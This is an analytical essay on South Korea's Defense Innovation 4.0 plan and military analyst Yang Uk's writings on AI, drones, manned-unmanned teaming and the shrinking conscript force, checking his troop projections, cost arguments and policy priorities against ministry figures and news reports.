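# Yang Uk on Defense Innovation 4.0 and South Korea's military use of AI

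## What was Defense Innovation 4.0, and who is Yang Uk?

Defense Innovation 4.0 was a plan to rebuild South Korea's armed forces around artificial intelligence, drones and robots. The government of President Yoon Suk-yeol outlined it in 2022 and announced the full "basic plan" in March 2023. The main reasons officials gave were North Korea's growing nuclear and missile forces and a birth rate so low that the country will soon have too few young men to fill its conscript army. Yang Uk is a military analyst at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a private think tank in Seoul. He wrote about the plan while it was taking shape and still writes about the drone and AI programs that followed it.

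### Conscription, North Korea and the birth rate

The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice, and no peace treaty followed. South Korea has kept a large conscript force ever since. Able-bodied men must serve, currently for 18 months in the Army. The Army is by far the largest service and guards most of the line along the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas.

The size of a conscript force depends on how many men enter each year and how long they serve. If 200,000 men a year serve for 18 months, about 300,000 conscripts are in uniform at any time. A fall in births cuts the yearly intake about twenty years later. *국방혁신 4.0* ("Defense Innovation 4.0"), the Ministry of National Defense's 2022 outline of the plan, projects that the number of 20-year-old men will fall from 290,000 in 2021 to 135,000 in 2040. The ministry called the steep decline starting in 2035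 the second demographic cliff, after a first around 2020.

North Korea has become more dangerous. In 2010 it sank the South Korean corvette Cheonan and shelled Yeonpyeong Island, and its nuclear and missile programs have advanced considerably since then. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on its alliance with the United States and on what it calls the three-axis system. *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*, by the Asia Economy reporter Yang Nak-gyu (not Yang Uk), describes the three axes. The first, Kill Chain, is the ability to spot preparations for an attack and strike first. The second is missile defense. The third is massive retaliation against targets that include North Korea's command headquarters.

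### Earlier reforms

Plans to reform the South Korean military usually come with a new president. Under Roh Tae-woo, the 818 Plan gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff operational command of forces that the separate services had run. Roh Moo-hyun began Defense Reform 2020 in 2005, and the later plans descend from it. According to Brookings' *Korean defense reform*, a history of these efforts, it was meant to cut the armed forces from about 650,000 to 500,000 by 2020 and shorten service from 24 months to 18. Better weapons would make up for the smaller force, and career volunteers would eventually fill 40 percent of the ranks.

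His successors kept the 500,000 target but changed much else. Lee Myung-bak's government slowed the troop cuts and stopped shortening military service once it reached 21 months. After the Cheonan sinking, it produced Defense Reform 307, a list of 73 tasks that put the immediate threat from North Korea ahead of the more distant future. Park Geun-hye's government followed with Defense Reform 1430. Moon Jae-in's government named its plan Defense Reform 2.0 to recall Roh Moo-hyun's, and returned to the goal of 18 months' service. The ministry announced the plan on July 27, 2018, as Cha (2018) notes in *『국방개혁 2.0』의 의미와 과제* ("The meaning and tasks of Defense Reform 2.0"), and the detailed basic plan followed in January 2019.

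The troop cuts did happen. Asia Economy, citing a study from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a state-funded research institute, gives an authorized strength of 500,000 for 2022 and an actual strength of only 480,000 at the end of that year. Replacing the troops with technology was less successful. In its 2022 outline, the Ministry of National Defense conceded that the reforms begun in 2006 had made a heavy military somewhat lighter but had made limited progress in substituting quality for quantity. It blamed a gradual approach and a reform framework that tried to cover every part of defense at once and could not adopt new technology quickly. Yang Uk also says that a weapons system takes about ten years to go from planning to use, twice a South Korean president's single term.

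### From the 2022 outline to the 2023 basic plan

Yoon took office in May 2022. On July 22 Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop briefed him on plans for units that would mix soldiers with unmanned systems, as Yang Nak-gyu reported in *Establishment of Military Forces Equipped with Manned and Unmanned Systems*. By August 10 the ministry had 16 projects in five areas ready to include in a basic plan, and the written outline dates from September. The basic plan was announced in March 2023, according to You and Kihl (2023) in *AI 공격용 드론 개발 방향 및 시사점* ("Development directions for AI attack drones") and Kim (2023) in *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰* ("The state of core defense AI technology").

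The "4.0" refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label in South Korea for AI, big data, robotics and similar technologies. It also marks the plan as the fourth big overhaul since the founding of the armed forces. The first three were the 818 Plan, then a five-year development plan in the 1990s, then "defense reform" in the 2000s. Everything from Defense Reform 2020 through Moon's Defense Reform 2.0 therefore counts as the third overhaul, and "4.0" does not continue Moon's numbering.

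The five areas changed between the outline and the finished plan, which the ministry describes in English in *Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*.

| 2022 outline | Finished plan |
|---|---|
| Redesign defense research and the process for acquiring weapons | Kept, listed last |
| Widen the technology base, including AI, data and cooperation with the United States | No longer a separate area |
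| Optimize the structure and running of the military | Structure, education and training |
| Develop new strategy and operational concepts | Kept |
| Acquire core advanced forces, including the three-axis system | Core advanced forces |
| (no separate area) | Counter North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles, listed first |

The most important difference is in the last row. The outline listed the three-axis system as one item under advanced weapons, while the finished plan put countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles ahead of everything else, including AI. Yoon set similar priorities at a meeting in May 2023, putting surveillance of the whole of North Korea, precision strike and layered air defense at the top of the list, as reported in Asia Economy's *Yoon Emphasizes Combat-Ready Strong Military*. Writing about the outline in autumn 2022, Yang Uk placed the plan's emphasis on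 defense AI, mixed units of soldiers and machines, and a joint command network modeled on the American JADC2 (Yang (2022), *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야*, "AI dronebots and a manned-unmanned force must stop future threats"). His account is a fair summary of the outline but fits the finished plan less well.

The Ministry of National Defense divided the work into periods ending in 2027, 2032 and 2040, so most of it fell to later presidents. One effect it expected was that a smaller force built on manned and unmanned systems would "resolve the problem of manpower shortage".

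### Soldiers, drones and robots in one unit

That promise rests on manned-unmanned teaming, or MUM-T, in which soldiers or crewed vehicles fight as one unit with drones and robots. A machine goes ahead to look, draw fire or attack, and people direct it and use what it finds. Yang defines MUM-T as joining AI-based robotic combat systems to manned units to increase their fighting power. It depends heavily on radio links. The first recommendation in Na and Kim's (2024) KIDA brief, *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고* ("Thoughts on developing MUM-T"), is for communications and data links that work in any battlefield conditions.

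"Dronebot", from "drone" and "robot", is the Army's word for unmanned systems that scout, strike and carry supplies. Yang dates the Army's first dronebots to 2019. Army TIGER, begun under Moon, is the Army's program for future combat units, which links soldiers, vehicles and drones in one network. Asia Economy's *Combat Systems Integrated with Advanced Technologies* describes how these units are meant to fight. Reconnaissance drones film the enemy while AI analyzes the video, attack drones strike based on that analysis, and infantry in wheeled armored vehicles move in to finish the fight. Command posts and individual soldiers see the same picture.

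Under Defense Innovation 4.0, each service was to have a pilot unit. The Army chose part of its 25th Division to test unmanned combat vehicles and drones alongside attack helicopters. A Navy flotilla was to clear mines with minehunters and autonomous detection systems, and an Air Force fighter wing was to test flying jets in formation with stealthy drones. The Marines were to land with robots that remove obstacles.

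The Ministry of National Defense planned to introduce autonomy in stages, starting with remote-controlled systems, then running trials of automation, then spreading semi-automated systems more widely, and finally reaching full automation. Each service would test equipment in its pilot unit and fix problems before other units received it. The ministry wanted its early demonstrations to include an unmanned guard system for the general outposts, the chain of positions just south of the DMZ. A separate roadmap set out the stages for developing the AI itself.

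### New institutions, and what happened to them after Yoon

Yoon created a presidential committee to oversee the effort. The Cabinet approved the decree for it in December 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to create presidential defense innovation committee* (2022). Yoon chaired its first meeting on May 11, 2023. Its eight civilian members were four former senior military officers and four specialists in science and technology. Yang was not among them. Kim (2023) reported in *Yoon calls for 'massive' military upgrades at defense committee launch* that Yoon said he had modeled the committee on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board.

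A Drone Operations Command followed in 2023. The Ministry of National Defense's draft decree for the command, *드론작전사령부령안* (2023), cites the basic plan and North Korea's drone incursion of December 26, 2022 as reasons for creating it. In April 2024 the ministry opened a defense AI center with about 110 civilian and military staff. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the center's work would include manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) and battlefield awareness.

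The National Assembly impeached Yoon after he declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung won the election that June. In September the ministry started work on a new "Basic Plan for Defense Reform", due by mid-2026 and looking ahead to 2040, according to Asia Economy's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*. The name brought back the older term "reform", though Yoon's "innovation" plan had also rested on the National Defense Reform Act. On January 2, 2026 the ministry's Defense Innovation Planning Office became the Defense Reform Planning Office and lost its independent standing.

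The policy survived better than its name. The same reorganization created an assistant vice minister to oversee AI and a bureau to plan it (Asia Economy, *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Assistant Vice Minister to Oversee AI*). Kim (2026) reported in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* that by August 2026 the ministry was launching 20 projects under a new label, "Defense AX" (AI transformation). Lee's ministry also wants AI surveillance to replace most of the troops at guard posts near the DMZ, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Drone Operations Command is due to become a Defense Drone Headquarters.

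### Yang Uk's career and writings

Yang came to policy research from business. He founded and ran IntelEdge, one of South Korea's first private military companies, and has worked for more than 20 years in the defense industry and private military enterprises, according to the author's note in Yang (2026), *South Korea's Drone Security*. He has a doctorate in military strategy from Korea National Defense University, which belongs to the defense ministry. He directed a center on weapons of mass destruction at the Korea Defense Security Forum, was an adjunct professor at Hannam University in 2020, and was at Asan by October 2022. He has sat on policy advisory committees for the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Joint Chiefs of Staff, defense ministry and presidential security office, and he teaches at the Korea Military Academy.

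This background is a good reason to take him seriously on practical matters, such as how long a weapon takes to reach the troops or which components South Korean firms cannot make. It also calls for some care, because he advises the institutions whose programs he judges and spent most of his career in an industry that gains when the military buys more equipment. Nothing in his published work shows that these ties decide his conclusions, and he is often hard on the ministry. In Yang (2024), *우크라이나 전장의 드론과 북한, 그리고 피의 교훈* ("Drones on the Ukrainian battlefield, North Korea, and the lesson of blood"), he called the country's drone industry fragile and too dependent on Chinese parts, and he complained about drone shows staged for display. Still, his criticism nearly always ends in a call for more drones or faster work on them, so his evidence on that point deserves the closest scrutiny.

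Yang's October 2022 column also sides firmly with South Korean conservatives in their decades-long argument with liberals over how to approach North Korea. He faulted Moon's government for failing to name the enemy and described Yoon's approach as a return to normal.

His writing on the plan is scattered. He reviewed its predecessor in Yang (2020), *『국방개혁 2.0』 의 정예군* ("The elite force of Defense Reform 2.0"), and complained in the subtitle of missing strategic direction and technical detail. In his two 2022 columns he assessed the outline, because the basic plan did not exist yet. A few searches in Korean and English turned up nothing by him from 2023, when a verdict on the finished plan would have been most useful. In his December 2024 column on Ukraine, he called MUM-T an unavoidable choice for a country running short of soldiers, but did not mention Defense Innovation 4.0 by name. He also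 described the military's use of AI in surveillance as a "logical starting point" in an interview with Korea Pro, a news service covering South Korea. He looked back on the plan as a whole only in a 2025 column, and his 2026 pieces are mostly about drones.

Most of these texts are newspaper and magazine columns, a few pages long, with figures but usually no references. Asan reposts them with a notice that they are not the institute's official position. Yang argues at length in the 2020 and 2026 briefs, which appeared in Asan's own series.

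## Can unmanned systems make up for missing conscripts?

Yang argued for replacing missing conscripts with machines in a newspaper column in December 2022 and again in May 2025. In the first column, he wrote that about 280,000 young men a year had been reaching the age of service, and that the number would drop to about 130,000 by around 2038. In the 2040s, South Korea would struggle to keep even 350,000 people in uniform with conscription still in place. Weapons that need a lot of people, such as tanks and self-propelled guns, could then no longer form the core of the force. AI and unmanned systems would have to take over that role, and many older weapons would remain in use as unmanned versions.

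The second column compares South Korea's troop numbers with North Korea's. Yang put the South's strength at about 477,000 at the end of 2023, some 22,000 below the official target, a shortfall equal to about six Army brigades. He expected troop numbers to stay near 470,000 for five or six years, fall below 400,000 in 2038 and reach 350,000 in the 2040s. North Korea has about 1.2 million troops, and he thinks it will keep at least a million even as its population shrinks. Longer military service would easily solve the problem, but he considers that impossible in a democracy, so he calls manned-unmanned teaming a necessity.

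### How fast the force is shrinking

Yang's figure of 280,000 is the number of men who reach the age of service, and far fewer enter the military. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *2025 국방통계 연보* (2025), a statistical yearbook, about 186,000 conscripts and enlisted volunteers joined each year from 2022 to 2024, when the services had planned for 206,000 to 215,000. If each serves 18 months, 186,000 recruits a year are enough to maintain a force of about 279,000. With roughly 200,000 officers and sergeants, the total is about 479,000, very close to Yang's figure for 2023.

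Yang dates the drop a little early. The Ministry of National Defense expects the number of men aged 20 to fall to about 130,000 in 2040, two years later than Yang does, and its *Defense Innovation 4.0* page still projects 230,000 in 2035. Most of the fall therefore comes between 2035 and 2040. If a weapon takes ten years to reach the troops, as Yang says, the machines meant for 2035 should already be in development.

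Yang's forecast of total troop numbers closely follows one by Cho Kwan-ho of the research institute KIDA. Cho estimated that the force would average about 470,000 troops for ten years, then fall to 396,000 by 2038 (Lee 2023, *Can Korea tackle shrinking military manpower?*). The National Assembly Library's *데이터로 보는 병역자원* (2023) ("Military manpower in data") lists the assumptions: 18 months' service in the Army, 87 percent of examined men fit for active duty, and a constant 200,000 officers and sergeants. That would leave 196,000 enlisted soldiers in 2038, slightly fewer than the officers and sergeants.

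Cho's projection stops in 2038, but Yang's 350,000 for the 2040s is plausible. In April 2026 Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that the number of conscripts would fall from 220,000 to about 160,000, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. He based this on about 118,000 births in 2023, presumably of boys. The 160,000 must be the number serving at one time, because that many boys cannot supply 160,000 recruits a year. Adding 200,000 officers and sergeants gives a force of 360,000.

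The near-term forecast soon proved too high. In May 2025, Yang predicted about 470,000 troops, but the ministry's figure for that July was 450,000, down 20 percent in six years, according to Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025). That was also below 464,000, the lowest figure in the first ten years of KIDA's forecast. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since neither Yang nor the news reports explain exactly who is counted. For instance, only one of the totals could include conscripts who serve full time but live at home.

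A shortage of officers and sergeants is a more likely cause, because KIDA assumed there would be no such shortage. Siow reported in *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might* that the force was 50,000 troops below the level the ministry considers necessary for full readiness, with sergeants especially scarce. The National Assembly Library found that applications to become a sergeant fell by a third between 2017 and 2022, and applications for the two main officer courses fell by almost half. If this continues, the force will shrink to Yang's figure of 350,000 sooner than expected.

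The table puts these figures beside the earlier counts in the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020).

| Date | Troops | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 618,000 | Ministry count |
| 2020 | 555,000 | Ministry count |
| End of 2023 | 477,000 | Yang |
| July 2025 | 450,000 | Ministry report |
| 2038 | 396,000 | KIDA projection |
| 2040s | 350,000 | Yang's projection |

### Odds of two or three to one

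By Yang's figures, North Korea's advantage in troops was 2.5 to 1 in 2023 (1.2 million against 477,000) and will be about 2.9 to 1 in the 2040s (1 million against 350,000). He cites Clausewitz's *On War* for the rule that an army can hardly win once the enemy has two or three times as many men. That is a fair reading of Clausewitz, who drew the line at about double and treated Frederick the Great's victories at Leuthen and Rossbach as rare exceptions.

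But South Korea is already past the rule's limit, so either it would lose a war today or something besides headcount decides the outcome. Yang plainly believes the latter. A month earlier, in *격동의 2025년 안보, 한국군이 준비할 새로운 미래* ("Security in a turbulent 2025 and the new future the South Korean military should prepare"), Yang (2025) had argued that without nuclear weapons, the North is no match for the South. The South has about 2,000 tanks, half as many as the North, but around 80 percent of them are third-generation or better, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the North's. He counted some 300 modern fighters in the South and fewer than 20 in the North, and the South's pilots fly 130 hours a year while the North's fly fewer than 20. Cheap drones were to offset the North's remaining advantage in numbers. This version of his argument is more convincing, and in it drones are one advantage among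 several.

The ratio also depends on which forces are counted. In 2020 Yang compared ground forces alone, North Korea's 1.1 million against the 365,000 planned for the South Korean Army in 2022, and got 3 to 1. None of his ratios include reservists. The North's million is also an estimate. *軍隊の規模* ("The size of the military"), a chapter from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, notes that the most widely used estimate suddenly rose around the time President Carter's plan to withdraw American troops from South Korea collapsed. Some Japanese researchers have doubted that estimate ever since.

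### Ukraine as evidence

Yang cites Ukraine as evidence that drones can overcome such odds. He says 360,000 Ukrainian troops held their own against 900,000 Russians because even squads used drones every day. That ratio is 2.5 to 1, the same as in Korea. He gives no source for the figures, and other counts are quite different. In January 2025, President Zelensky said Ukraine had 880,000 troops facing about 600,000 Russians inside the country.

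Drones clearly helped Ukraine, but it is much harder to show that they explain its survival, because Russia also had them in large numbers and Ukraine was defending its own ground with Western artillery and air defenses. In October 2022, Yang credited other factors, namely American and NATO help with cyber and electronic warfare, and satellite communications.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers counts against the strongest form of Yang's claim. Ukraine lowered its minimum draft age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, when drones were already widespread at the front, so drones had not removed the need for infantry. One of Yang's examples also suggests that troop numbers still matter. To show how serious a shortfall of 22,000 troops is, he notes that about 12,000 North Koreans contributed greatly to Russia's victory in Kursk. This evidence doesn't contradict the more modest claim that an army short of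 soldiers fights better with drones than without them.

North Korea would have drones too. Yang wrote in 2025 that the North was ahead of the South in manned-unmanned teaming because it had learned it in combat. In 2026 he wrote that the North wants to use one-way attack drones to cancel out the South Korean and American advantage in conventional weapons. If both Koreas learn to use drones well, troop numbers will start to matter again.

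The Ministry of National Defense took a lesson about manpower from the same war. Its *예비전력정책서* ("Reserve forces policy", December 2025) argues that a country's survival in war depends on mobilizing large numbers of people at the start. The ministry wants 50,000 part-time "standing reservists" by 2040, up from 3,700 in 2025, most of them training 30 days a year. Some rear divisions would consist mainly of reservists, freeing active soldiers for other units. Reservists can fill some posts instead of machines, but they come from the same shrinking population. KIDA expects the total number of reservists to fall from 2.56 million in 2025 to 0.9 million in 2046.

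### Longer service, or a choice of terms

Kim Yeoul-soo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs told Lee in 2023 that longer service was feasible and relatively easy. A force of 350,000 with 200,000 officers and sergeants has 150,000 conscripts, which means 100,000 recruits a year serving 18 months. Raising the term to 24 months would add 50,000 troops. Getting back to 300,000 conscripts would take 36 months, twice the present term. Yang's judgment that longer service is politically impossible looks sound for a 36-month term, but a six-month extension is harder to rule out. Yang does not discuss drafting women, which Kim wanted the government to consider more actively.

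In his May 2025 column, Yang mainly attacked a campaign proposal to let young men choose between 10 months as conscripts and 36 months as paid volunteers. He did not name the candidate, but the proposal was Lee Jae-myung's. Yang wrote that if the great majority chose 10 months, service would be eight months shorter and the military would lose 120,000 troops.

If 300,000 enlisted soldiers each serve 18 months, the military needs 200,000 recruits a year. If a share *s* of recruits choose 10 months and the rest choose 36, the average term is 10*s* + 36(1 − *s*), or 36 − 26*s* months. The number in uniform is 200,000 times that average, divided by 12.

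| Share choosing 10 months | Average term (months) | Enlisted troops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0 | 383,000 | +83,000 |
| 69% | 18.0 | 300,000 | none |
| 80% | 15.2 | 253,000 | −47,000 |
| 90% | 12.6 | 210,000 | −90,000 |
| 97% | 10.8 | 180,000 | −120,000 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 167,000 | −133,000 |

With the actual intake of 186,000, cutting eight months from every recruit's service removes 124,000 troops. For the force to shrink by 120,000, as Yang says, about 97 percent of recruits would have to choose the short term, which is far more than a great majority. He may have assumed that everyone would.

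He was probably still right that troop numbers would fall. To keep the force the same size, about 62,000 men a year would have to sign up for three years, but fewer than 35,000 people applied to become sergeants in 2022. If 35,000 a year took the long option, the loss would be about 58,000 troops, roughly half his figure. An abrupt switch would also cause a temporary dip, even with 69 percent choosing 10 months. After 18 months, all the conscripts on the old terms would have left, while the number of three-year volunteers would still be growing. Only about 208,000 enlisted troops would be serving then, and it would take another 18 months to get back to 300,000.

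The government has since moved away from the plan Yang criticized. In April 2026 Ahn described a system that keeps the draft and lets conscripts become technical sergeants during their service (The Korea Times). If everyone else still serves 18 months, each volunteer adds to the force. President Lee pressed for the reform again in August (Yi, 2026, *Lee pushes for 'selective enlistment' to build smart, strong armed forces*). His office said the reform would start in 2027 and that details would come by the end of 2026 (The Asia Business Daily, *Blue House*). The former conservative lawmaker Yu Seung-min still describes it as a choice between long service with higher pay and short service with lower pay (Herald Business). Yang's objection applies only if the final terms shorten ordinary service.

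### Who runs the machines?

Cha Du-hyeogn (2024), a colleague of Yang's at Asan, objects to replacing soldiers with technology. In *건군 돼야 강군도 가능하다* ("Only a healthy military can be a strong one"), Cha argues that technology mostly changes what soldiers do. Drones and combat robots need operators, and the networks that connect them need even more people to run and protect them. Cha adds that the US military, the model of a high-tech force, has about 1.38 million active troops, only slightly fewer than the 1.4 million of the early 2000s. The point about operators is stronger than this comparison, which is weak evidence because the United States has worldwide commitments and never set out to replace a shrinking pool of conscripts.

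*The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness*, a simulation study about South Korea, supports both sides. Unmanned units consistently outperformed human soldiers in its simulated battles, but the study also notes that such systems need a great deal of maintenance and repair. That work requires technicians and experienced sergeants, the people South Korea is finding hardest to recruit. A robot that frees two riflemen but requires one more sergeant may reduce the total number of people needed while worsening the most severe shortage. Ahn's ministry seems to recognize this, since it wants about 50,000 people who can operate advanced weapons.

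Drones can watch a valley and attack whatever enters it, but troops still have to search buildings, take prisoners and hold the ground. In 2020 Yang noted that the Army was cutting its divisions from 39 to 33 while giving each corps a larger area to cover. The official plan was to compensate with better surveillance, mobility and firepower, but Yang left open whether the services could fight together well enough for that to work.

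Yang's main reply to such worries is that machines would fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them. He also wants more from each conscript. In 2025 he wrote that South Korea should train its "smart and agile" young soldiers as experts in modern war and give them more authority and responsibility. That makes sense for a squad that has to launch a drone without waiting for permission. But experts take time to train, and conscripts serve only 18 months, so they would leave soon after becoming experts. This is a good argument for the longer-serving volunteers that the selective system was meant to produce.

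Yang doesn't estimate how many soldiers machines could replace, either in his 2020 brief or in his 2022 and 2025 columns. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether 350,000 people with drones would be enough. South Korean researchers concluded in July 2025 that the country needs at least 500,000 soldiers to defend against an attack from the North, according to Ada Derana's *South Korea military shrinks by 20% due to low birthrate* (2025). By that standard, machines and other measures would have to make up for 150,000 people. The ministry has given a figure for one job. It plans to cut the troops at guard posts near the DMZ from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, mostly by using AI surveillance, Stars and Stripes reported. That would save 16,000 soldiers, about a ninth of the 150,000.

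## Did Yang think the plan could work, and what did he want done first?

Yang doubted in 2020 that the military would have useful dronebots soon, was more hopeful about Defense Innovation 4.0 in 2022, and by 2025 thought North Korea was ahead in practice. Although his verdict changed, he kept returning to weak drone makers, poor radio links, slow procurement and too little testing.

### Ten years or more for a squad

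In his October 2020 brief on Defense Reform 2.0, Yang wrote that South Korea might already have enough strike weapons to disable the North's forces but lacked surveillance and reconnaissance. A platoon could not send up a drone to see the size and route of an attack, and he thought platoons and squads might need more than ten years before they could operate dronebots. The Army had been far more optimistic, setting up a dronebot combat group in September 2018 and seeking dronebot units at every level, including battalions, from 2021. Yang wrote that the group had only begun to develop its concepts.

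Yang wrote that South Korean firms could not yet build dronebots for a modern battlefield. The drones' control links used mobile-phone frequencies, which made them hard to rely on in war. The military's new communications network, TICN, had begun to reach troops only in 2017, and it used WiBro, a wireless technology the military was already replacing with LTE.

He also faulted the services for testing too little. He wrote that talk of "lethality" and "survivability" was wordplay unless each weapon came with figures from combat or from repeated, realistic trials. The services did not have enough money of their own for such trials.

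His example was the exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a soldier carry heavy loads. The US Army needs 96 hours to get its leading infantry brigade to an overseas base, so troops must be able to fight for four days without reinforcements or supplies. An exoskeleton therefore has to run for 96 hours, and no rechargeable battery could last that long. This is a good way to judge a technology, because it turns what troops need into a number that engineers can test. But 96 hours is too strict, because soldiers can swap batteries or recharge them from a vehicle, and South Korean troops would be fighting at home, close to their depots. Small battery-powered drones usually fly for less than an hour, so they would fail the same test, yet Yang considers them essential.

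Yang's ten-year forecast has held up well so far. In May 2025 he wrote that even battalions, let alone platoons, could not use drones freely. Bahk (2026) reports in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* that the Army began testing its first squad of soldiers and machines in July 2026.

### Networks first, and a roadmap

By October 2022 Yang was more hopeful. He thought Defense Innovation 4.0 could outlast Yoon's presidency, because Moon's government had already started planning for manned-unmanned teaming in response to the same fall in population. He wanted Yoon's government to set goals it could reach before leaving office, so that the results would prove the plan was heading in the right direction. He also wanted a reliable, high-capacity communications network, since neither AI nor unmanned systems would work without one.

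Yang was right that the policy could survive a change of government. It is harder to find goals that can be met within a single term. If a new weapon takes ten years, a government with a five-year term can finish software, networks and trial units, but few weapons. That is a good reason to put networks first, although they can be slow too, as was the case with TICN, the military's tactical communications network.

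In the same column, Yang passed on the Ministry of National Defense's timetable for military AI.

| Date | What the ministry planned | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | AI that analyzes images and other intelligence in surveillance systems | Defense AI center opened in April 2024; AI surveillance at guard posts is part of a plan that runs to 2040 |
| By 2027 | Semi-autonomous combat vehicles and unmanned boats, with AI that recognizes and judges | Army testing one squad; company-sized trials due in 2027 |
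| From 2028 | Full autonomy, with AI that also makes decisions | Battalion-sized trials due in 2028 |

At an Army exercise in October 2026, software recommended weapons and a battalion commander decided whether to fire. The Army still wants to move from one operator per drone to one person supervising several, Bahk reported. Aircraft are at a similar stage. Korea Aerospace Industries recently flew a crewed FA-50 light fighter and an experimental jet drone 9 to 30 meters apart for about 20 minutes, according to *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形* ("South Korea's drone combat system takes shape faster"), an article in a Chinese military newspaper (Liu, 2026). In the next stage, the pilot is supposed to direct the drone in flight.

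The 2027 stage will therefore probably consist mostly of trials. The ministry has more flexibility with the last stage, since "from 2028" is only a starting date. Yang reported these dates without comment, although two years earlier he had expected that squads would not get basic dronebots until about 2030 or later. He would have done better to apply his own test and ask what numerical targets each stage had to meet.

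### North Korea ahead in practice

North Korea's lead in manned-unmanned teaming comes from combat experience in Russia's war, where its forces had suffered about 4,000 casualties by Yang's count in May 2025. Only around 1 percent of its soldiers had gone to the war, so the lead depends on how well they teach the rest.

The North is trying to spread the lesson. Yang's May 2026 brief describes a March exercise in which one-way attack drones struck first, anti-tank missiles hit what was left, and tanks then broke through. He expected front-line guard posts to be among the drones' first targets in a war. In late October the North ran tests that simulated mass drone strikes on mock South Korean guard posts and US tanks, according to IANS's *South Korea launches new drone headquarters to bolster unmanned capabilities* (2026). These tests are good evidence of what the North intends, but weaker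 evidence that it could carry out such strikes against jamming and live fire.

### Slow procurement and a weak industry

In April 2025 Yang said it took an average of 14 years to acquire a new weapon, up from the roughly ten he had given in 2022. In a column of May 18, 2026, he wrote that the procurement system is designed for years of testing and production, while AI software changes within weeks or months. As a result, he wrote, the military was adding a few AI functions to its existing platforms and buying small numbers of expensive drones. He added that private AI companies found it hard to help because the military restricts access to its data, offers few places to test and requires complicated certification.

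Yang blames the weakness of the drone industry partly on a government rule that reserved military drones for small and medium-sized firms from the mid-2000s until 2020. The rule kept out large companies that could have mass-produced drones, while the small firms got too few orders to grow. Because it ended in 2020, the rule explains the late start better than it explains the slow progress since. Besides the reliance on Chinese parts, Yang complained in 2025 that some sellers were passing off Chinese drones as Korean and that secure communications requirements had raised prices.

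Yang puts the military's drone fleet at about 1,200. In March 2026 he compared this with about 12,000 American and 5,000 Chinese drones to show how far behind South Korea was. Two months later, he used the same figure to rank South Korea second in Asia, behind China. The mix is more informative than the total, because many of the drones are for reconnaissance and very few can attack.

### Cheap drones and wartime production

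Yang's case for cheap drones rests largely on price. He writes in his May brief that a $1,000 first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the operator steers through its camera, can destroy a $5 million tank, a cost ratio of 5,000 to 1. A $30,000 Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, can make the defender use up a $4 million Patriot PAC-3 interceptor, a ratio of 133 to 1. Yang credits his cost table to a 2025 conference paper by Laviniu Bojor and colleagues, *The $500 Drone That Kills a $3M Tank*, whose title gives different prices for the drone and the tank.

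These ratios leave out the drones that miss. If ten FPV drones fail for each one that destroys a tank, the ratio drops from 5,000 to about 450, which is still a bargain. But in the last line of Yang's table, a $3,000 interceptor drone brings down a $30,000 Shahed, which gives the defender a 10-to-1 advantage. The table therefore does not support his claim, in the brief's English summary, that drone economics "fundamentally favor the attacker".

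Cheap drones help only a country that can keep replacing them, so Yang cares more about wartime production than about stocks. This is part of what he calls drone security, a nation's ability to keep detection, decision and strike connected despite heavy losses. It covers four things:

- drones and the defenses against them
- production and supply chains
- data and communications networks
- command systems with AI support

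The hardest problem for the networks, he thinks, is securing radio frequencies for drones alone. He had complained about frequencies six years earlier.

His May 18 column sets out five priorities:

1. Rebuild command and control around AI.
2. Acquire large numbers of cheap drones and other unmanned systems.
3. Build data stores and cloud computing for AI, and treat them as strategic assets.
4. Bring private AI companies and the military together.
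5. Work out how to control AI and manage its speed, as part of deterrence.

Putting command ahead of drones is consistent with his 2022 call for networks first. But nine days later, he wrote in the brief that South Korea first had to make key parts at home and build a supply chain it could trust. Each priority is sensible, but he doesn't estimate costs in either text or say what the military should give up to pay for them.

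### The "500,000 drone warriors"

Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back wants every member of the armed forces to learn to fly a drone, under a program called "500,000 drone warriors". Yang cites it as an example of the mistaken belief that more operators and equipment are enough for drone operations. The program teaches people to fly training drones, he writes, without explaining how units would use drones in battle. He adds that the domestic industry was struggling to supply even the training drones, and that critics dismiss the program as a show.

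The ministry now plans to introduce about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and around 60,000 by 2029, roughly one per squad, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*. An official said every service member should be able to operate a drone as they use a personal firearm.

This is a better case than Yang allows, because he wants squads to use drones every day, and that takes far more operators than a specialist command could provide. His point about tactics still stands, because besides flying drones, a squad has to find targets, cope with jamming and stay clear of friendly aircraft. Liu adds that training 500,000 people will require many instructors and careful management of radio spectrum and airspace.

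### The fight over the drone command

The Drone Operations Command became a political target because of a drone incursion into North Korea under Yoon. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) reported that a court sentenced Yoon in June 2026 to 30 years in prison over the incursion, which prosecutors said was meant to justify his martial law bid. In March, when officials were discussing whether to abolish the command, Yang had warned against weakening the body in overall charge of drones just as drones were becoming more important. In May he wrote that political pressure had sharply reduced the military's drone operations.

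Yang treats the affair only as a source of pressure on the military. He also wants intelligence agencies to play a larger part in developing drones, partly for covert operations. After an incursion that led to a president's conviction, that proposal needs an explanation of who would supervise the agencies.

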